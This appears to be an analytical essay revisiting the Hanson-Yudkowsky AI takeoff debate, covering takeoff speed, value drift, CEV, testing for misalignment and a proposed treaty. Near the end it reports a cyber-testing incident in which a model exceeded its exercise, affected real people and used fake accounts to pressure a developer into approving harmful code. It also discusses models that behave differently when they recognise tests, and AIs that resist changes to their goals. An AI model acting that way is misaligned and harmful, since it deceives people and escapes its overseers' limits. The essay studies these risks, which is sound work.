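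1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall. The result could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how much weight each topic gets.

Several readers disagreed. One would have scored the third prediction for Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train new models from scratch and discard the old ones. Others pointed out that averaging the weights of two language models can combine what they know, though generally only if the two share a starting point and early training. On computing power, a reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have got a long way on the hardware they had if they'd had today's papers.

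The verdicts on sharing matter most for locality, which depends on whether companies can copy one another's methods. The evidence on this point favours Hanson. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, and the rest of the industry built on it. The transformer is a good candidate for the kind of deep insight Yudkowsky had in mind, yet it did not let one project pull ahead. He may have been right that a single insight can be powerful but wrong that it would stay with one project.

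In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He recalled arguing that humans can design cars without having a part of the brain for designing cars, and said that the language model GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had expected. 1a3orn searched the ebook for the car argument and did not find it. In the ebook, Yudkowsky does claim that an AI able to replace a human in a job like biology research could also learn many other jobs. That claim is similar but does not mention simplicity. Even so, GPT-3 fits his picture of general learning much better than Hanson's picture of many separately built skills.

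### AlphaGo Zero and the need for human data

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky wrote that discarding centuries of human Go knowledge had made it play better, after only three days of learning. He thought this looked much more like his hypothesis than Hanson's. Hanson answered that it was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

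Hanson's answer is fair, within limits. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and the rules determine who won. No such simulator exists for most of what people know about chemistry or running a company. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and far more complicated play, had to start by learning from human games. Language models, which are much more general, need to be trained on a large share of everything people have written. Google's "PaLM 2 Technical Report" credits eighteen authors for the work on data, more than for the architecture.

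This is good evidence about current methods, but bullet 1 is about a well-designed mind, and Yudkowsky would not call a language model one. He has attributed the recent reliance on computing power to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to a basic fact about computer science. On that view, almost no failure of existing AI could count against bullet 1, so the successes of existing AI should add little support for it. The best support comes from people, who learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. But this only shows that human efficiency is possible, while bullet 1 claims that a machine could do much better.

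### How far ahead could one project get?

The size of AI projects has counted against Yudkowsky's idea that a small team could pull ahead. Below Jotto999's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that nine people taking over the world looked even more improbable than in 2008, since important results increasingly came from giant projects. The commenter habryka replied that OpenAI had only about thirty employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps sixty at GPT-3. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on the contributors' list for GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as counterevidence. Christiano still thought Yudkowsky's view in 2008 had been better overall than Hanson's.

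A large company could also pull ahead, so a local takeoff requires a lead that outlasts it, but not necessarily a small team. In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that, all else equal, a faster rise is more likely to be local. The 2026 data on AI companies give a rough idea of how long a lead might last. If nostalgebraist is right, the training advance that doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024 didn't double Anthropic's until late 2025. A lag of about a year would be decisive in a FOOM lasting a week, but rivals would have time to catch up in one lasting two years, the fallback in bullet 3.

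METR's interviews at Anthropic suggest that a company can speed up without faster growth in computing power, which allows algorithms a larger role than the record from 2012 to 2020 does. But Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) observes that language models still seem to improve with scale. As long as they do, the companies with the most chips keep an advantage that a clever outsider cannot easily copy.

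### A different kind of AI

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a local takeoff could still happen because language models are the wrong kind of AI. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as roughly one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. Humans used it to learn to farm, do science and build rockets, although it did not evolve for any of these.

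Byrnes expects that once researchers discover this algorithm, they could train a human-level AI on something like a single gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. The *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes that language models continue to improve, estimates millions of person-years for the same step. If Byrnes is right, the takeoff would be sudden and local even if the AI never improved itself, so he reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion without bullet 2.

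Byrnes thinks such a valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered, because simple ideas can take a long time to find. One of his examples is causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Pearl and others found an elegant framework. He is in a small minority, and estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. His argument from the cortex makes another kind of AI plausible, but his estimates of the computing power and labour it would need rest on his own theory of how the brain works, which nobody has yet turned into a working AI.

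Astral Codex Ten also takes the possibility of a new kind of AI seriously, but expects it to help the existing companies. The essay applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up. Next time they will already have the computers, so several of them could adopt the new method at once.

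Byrnes would answer that huge data centres give little advantage if one graphics card is enough. But he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such an AI once the method is known, and he thinks the researchers closest to it publish their work openly. So one project could pull ahead only if it finished the remaining work before the others noticed. If that work took 30 person-years, a team of ten would need three years, long enough for a large company to overtake it, but if almost no work remained, nobody else would have time to react.

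## The claims about Friendly AI and the charge of taking over the world

If one project did pull ahead, much would depend on what its AI valued. Hanson thought this made Yudkowsky's plan look like a bid for power. In *Two Visions of Heritage* he described a team of geniuses building an AI that takes over the world and "forever loves what that genius team wants it to love". He called this AI "a God to rule us all", and expected its creators to tell it to love them, their descendants, their associates and their values. Two days earlier, in *Wrapping Up*, he had warned that most people who thought such a plan could work would see it as an act of war, however kind the AI's values were supposed to be. He added in brackets that Yudkowsky should push ahead anyway if he were sure.

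Hanson proposed more ordinary safeguards. He compared AI developers to pit bull owners, who should have to show that they can pay for any harm their dogs do. Developers and their insurers would then test AIs for ways they might hurt people, and slow down where necessary. In bullets 4 to 12, Yudkowsky answers the charge and asks for a much stricter standard of safety.

### Value drift and the billion changes

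Bullet 4 describes what Yudkowsky expected to happen by default. Researchers with shallow insights build an AI that starts to improve itself haphazardly. Each change makes it more capable, but some changes also shift its goals by accident (value drift). Eventually the AI becomes smart enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its goals, which then stay fixed forever.

In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Phil Goetz asked why an AI's values would freeze. The usual answer is that an AI judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. If its goal is to make paperclips, a version with a different goal would make fewer of them, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This applies to good goals as much as bad ones. In the case Yudkowsky hoped for (bullet 5), the programmers understand the AI so well that it can prove from the beginning that each change preserves its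 values, so they freeze before they can drift.

Yudkowsky wanted the guarantee to survive a billion changes made one after another. If each change has an independent chance p of corrupting the AI's values, the chance that they survive n changes is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the values have about a 37% chance of surviving them all. To raise this to 99%, the chance of failure per change has to fall to one in a hundred billion. Nobody could establish such a rate by testing, because it would take about 300 billion tests without a single failure to be 95% confident of it. This is a good reason to want a proof, since a single proof could cover all billion changes. The risk would then no longer build up with each change, and would come mainly from the chance that the proof depends on a false assumption.

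Yudkowsky specified that the guarantee should apply to the AI's "internal search criterion for actions", meaning the standard by which it ranks possible actions, and not to the consequences of what it does. A chess program that rewrites itself might prove that its new version still ranks moves by how likely they are to lead to checkmate, since that is a fact about its code. It could not prove that the new version will win, because that also depends on the opponent. Similarly, an AI might be able to prove that it will keep looking for good outcomes, but not that it will find them. A proof could preserve a bad criterion just as reliably, so the AI would also need the right values to start with.

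Yudkowsky's institute worked on proofs of this kind for years and ran into a problem in logic, which he and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 and called the Löbian obstacle. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. An AI that accepts only changes it can prove safe therefore cannot fully trust a successor that reasons in the same system. It could trust one that used a weaker system, but then each successor would be weaker than the last, so this would not work over a billion changes. Researchers found partial ways around the obstacle, but nobody has turned them into a method for building AI. Today's neural networks make the task harder because they contain no clearly written criterion that such a proof could be about.

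### Where the values come from

According to bullet 8, the AI would get its values by working out the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species. A reflective equilibrium is the set of views someone reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. People could reach different views depending on how they reasoned, so the AI would consider all the possibilities at once. It would then find what had the most coherent support among them and overwrite itself with new code based on that.

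Yudkowsky (2004) named this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, and the name is usually shortened to CEV. He did not treat the details as final. He joked in the introduction that the text should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and he later added that the insight had taken two days.

Goetz asked whether CEV could lead to a decision to abandon CEV. As bullet 8 describes it, it could, because the new code doesn't have to contain the procedure that produced it. But the new code would then need its own guarantee against value drift. Goetz also argued that values had developed through competition between groups, and that replacing them with one merged set would end this process. The commenter Vladimir replied that a collection of AIs whose values never settled would only add randomness. The disagreement is partly about what would make new values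 better. CEV relies on what people would endorse after reflection, while Goetz trusted competition, which can also reward values nearly everyone would hate.

Hanson's view was closer to Goetz's. He expected values to keep changing, and gave the example of ems who are only mildly upset at dying because recent copies of them are still alive. Yudkowsky asked what good things Hanson expected in a future where almost nobody valued them. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. This is a fair answer for a forecaster, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide what an AI should value.

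In bullets 6 and 7, Yudkowsky rules out programmers giving the AI their personal values or favourite ideas, such as socialism, libertarianism or making people happy. In bullet 9 he applies the rule to himself. He describes himself as strongly individualistic and says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He hopes a superintelligence would set up better rules and then withdraw, but he may not program this in because it is only one human mind's opinion. If humanity would want the same thing on reflection, CEV should lead to it anyway. If not, by programming it in he would be doing to everyone else what he hated people doing to him.

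The rule shows that Hanson was wrong about the plan in one important way, since Yudkowsky did not intend the AI to favour its creators. It also weakens Yudkowsky's defence in bullet 10, where he says that nobody could fairly call his scenario "a God to rule over us all" unless they would say the same of human ageing and death. He is defending the scenario he hopes for, but if people on reflection wanted a strict guardian, CEV would give them one, and he would have barred himself from preventing it.

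### Love and pie

Hanson replied in the comments that "even very meta loves are loves". Someone can love Suzy, or the woman a panel of judges selects, or the woman selected by a process that an AI designed. He accepted that Yudkowsky's love for the outcome of a process that considers many people's wants might be superior. But he said it was still Yudkowsky's love, and that many people would not be grateful to live under it.

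Yudkowsky answered that a person who chooses to share a pie among three people is acting on a value, fairness, but that this is still morally better than grabbing the whole pie. By Hanson's reasoning, he wrote, George Washington was "just a tyrant who wanted democracy". One reader objected that Washington had crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt by farmers against the new government's taxes.

Yudkowsky is right that sharing differs from seizing and that Hanson's argument would count against almost any arrangement. Hanson's preferred future of property rights and competition also depends on some people imposing rules that others would reject. But in the pie example, everybody knows what is being divided and who will share it. The builders of a CEV would have to decide whether animals or future people count, how far to extrapolate each person's wishes, and how much agreement is enough. These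 choices could change the result a great deal, and the rest of humanity would not have made them. So Yudkowsky's plan might be fair in its aims and still look hostile to people who had no say in it. Another reader pointed out that any group that disliked the project would try to finish its own AI first, and might put safety aside to do so.

### Unlimited power

Yudkowsky discussed this charge again in *Not Taking Over the World*. He argued that if an AI can improve itself extremely quickly, and its makers can specify its goals, then it takes some work to find a way *not* to take over the world. He asked Hanson what he would do if someone gave him unlimited power.

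Yudkowsky wrote that doing nothing with unlimited power is also a choice, because it leaves sick people sick and poor people poor. He would accept it from someone who didn't trust themselves to act without destroying the world, but he didn't think it was the best use of the power. He also tried to rule out the usual excuses. Someone with unlimited power doesn't need to watch other people in case they rebel. They also can't say that the AI has its own interests and will simply trade with humanity, because they could have built one with no feelings or interests.

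Yudkowsky had found such extreme cases useful. When he was younger, he wanted to become as intelligent as possible as fast as possible. Then he imagined having infinite computing power and realised that he could go on enlarging his mind forever, so "more" could not be the purpose of life. He began to ask what rate of growth would make a life go well.

Hanson replied with a different example, in which a dozen people stand around a pedestal holding a ring of power that makes whoever takes it invincible. He said that if he thought no deal was possible and somebody was about to grab the ring, he would grab it himself, provided he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and ask for advice.

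Yudkowsky called this an evasion, because he had asked what Hanson would do with the ring, not whether he would take it. Hanson then said he had not meant to criticise Yudkowsky's plans for such power, and that he approved of someone working on them even if they would probably never be needed. He objected that people who overestimated the chance of this scenario would neglect other important ones. He thought global warming also deserved real attention but got too much.

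The argument about tyranny therefore ended with more agreement than it began with. Hanson used "act of war" mainly to predict how others would react, and he would have risked the same reaction himself. Yudkowsky never showed how to avoid that reaction, although Hanson's example suggests an obvious first step would be to look for a deal before anyone tries to gain overwhelming power.

They still disagreed about priorities. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky could postpone his problem until it appeared. He took a similar view eleven years later, when AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) reports that he thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources then. People do know more now that they have capable AI systems to examine, but some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in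 2027, so there may be little time left to use that knowledge.

### "Make people happy"

In bullet 11, Yudkowsky says English sentences like "make people happy" cannot describe a Friendly AI's values. Language models have made this claim harder to defend because they usually respond sensibly to such sentences.

Matthew Barnett started a long dispute about this with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He claimed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had expected two separate difficulties. People would first have to specify a function that could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and then make an AI care about it. He did not accuse them of thinking that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably, and people could ask for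 its judgements and read them. Barnett thought this went a long way towards solving the first problem, and that MIRI should therefore have become more optimistic.

His evidence included a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. He explained that Mickey had left many other things he cared about out of the broom's objective. Language models rarely fail this way, since they generally do what the user meant.

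Yudkowsky and others replied below Barnett's post that knowing values differs from having them. Yudkowsky said he had always thought that getting an AI to model people accurately was straightforward in theory, and that shaping what it wants was hard. The complexity of human values matters because all that detail has to get into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. One commenter compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a random person, since both are easy to do but neither makes a powerful AI act on the answer. Another thought this was a bad analogy because a language model can be part of the AI that makes the decision, with access to everything that AI knows.

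Barnett seems right about the wording of bullet 11. A short English sentence can now specify something quite close to what people mean by it, because the model supplies the missing detail. Yudkowsky also badly misjudged when this would happen. In 2010 he praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The reply is stronger as a defence of bullet 11's other claim, that testing cannot guarantee an AI has taken on the right values.

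VojtaKovarik, another commenter, thought that current language models care about people's preferences, but not robustly. A robust model would keep its values in unfamiliar situations and when it became much more powerful. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could make models that users could not trick into breaking their rules, even without separate filters to catch the failures.

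### What testing can show

Anthropic tests its models for dangerous goals more thoroughly than anybody could have in 2008, but it does not claim to guarantee that they have none. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

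Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but did not redact anything.

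This strongly supports Yudkowsky's claim about testing. As Hanson had summarised it in *Wrapping Up*, an AI's values while it is weak are little evidence of its values once it is strong. If the main reason for confidence is that the models are still too weak, that reason will disappear as they improve.

A case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shows both the value and the limits of testing. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports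 that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code.

The tests did reveal the problem, as Hanson would have hoped, but only after the model had affected people outside the test. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated. Even 43 runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate was probably below about 7%. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more runs of the same kind will not settle the question.

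In bullet 12 Yudkowsky says that responsible researchers can tell strong assurances from weak ones and understand that one mistake could be fatal. METR's review is a good example of telling the two kinds of assurance apart. But companies keep releasing more capable models on weak assurances, and nobody has found a way to provide strong ones.

### From building it to banning it

For years Yudkowsky still proposed to build Friendly AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it". Hanson's charge, in its plain version, was therefore accurate, because a small private group did hope to make this decision for everyone.

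Yudkowsky has since lowered his technical aims. In a later post that Barnett quotes, he says he is no longer asking for "provable" alignment or for an AI with exactly human values. He would settle for one that almost certainly does not kill everyone, and thinks current methods are not on course to produce even that. Barnett reads CEV as something to hope for in an ideal world where people have solved the rest of the problem. In the dispute below Barnett's post, Yudkowsky called modern neural networks "incredibly opaque" and said people should try to give AI more modest values, such as corrigibility (accepting correction). This is a big change from bullet 5, where the ideal AI never alters its values. It also raises Hanson's question about power again, because a correctable AI serves whoever can correct it.

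Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no company or government should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They want an international agreement to stop the work, and MIRI includes a draft treaty in the book's online resources. The book tries to persuade people to share Yudkowsky's fears. Hanson remarked in 2008 that if most people did, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

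A treaty is much easier to defend against the charge of taking over the world, because governments would agree to it openly, but it would not remove all of Hanson's worries. The post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"* quotes him as wary of the global control needed to keep any team from creating AIs without officially approved values. A ban would need similar control over who may build advanced AI, but nobody would have to choose humanity's values.

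The case for a ban does not depend on a FOOM. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AIs goals that nobody chose, and that an AI able to overpower humanity would have reasons to do so. This could happen after decades of gradual progress and could involve many AIs instead of one. Speed still matters, because slow progress would give people more chances to find and correct mistakes in weaker systems. But nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it really could take over, so researchers might have to get its values right on the first attempt. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* treats this concern as separate from the book's central argument, and adds that it is harder to predict how an AI's motivations will apply in a new situation if they are unlike human ones.
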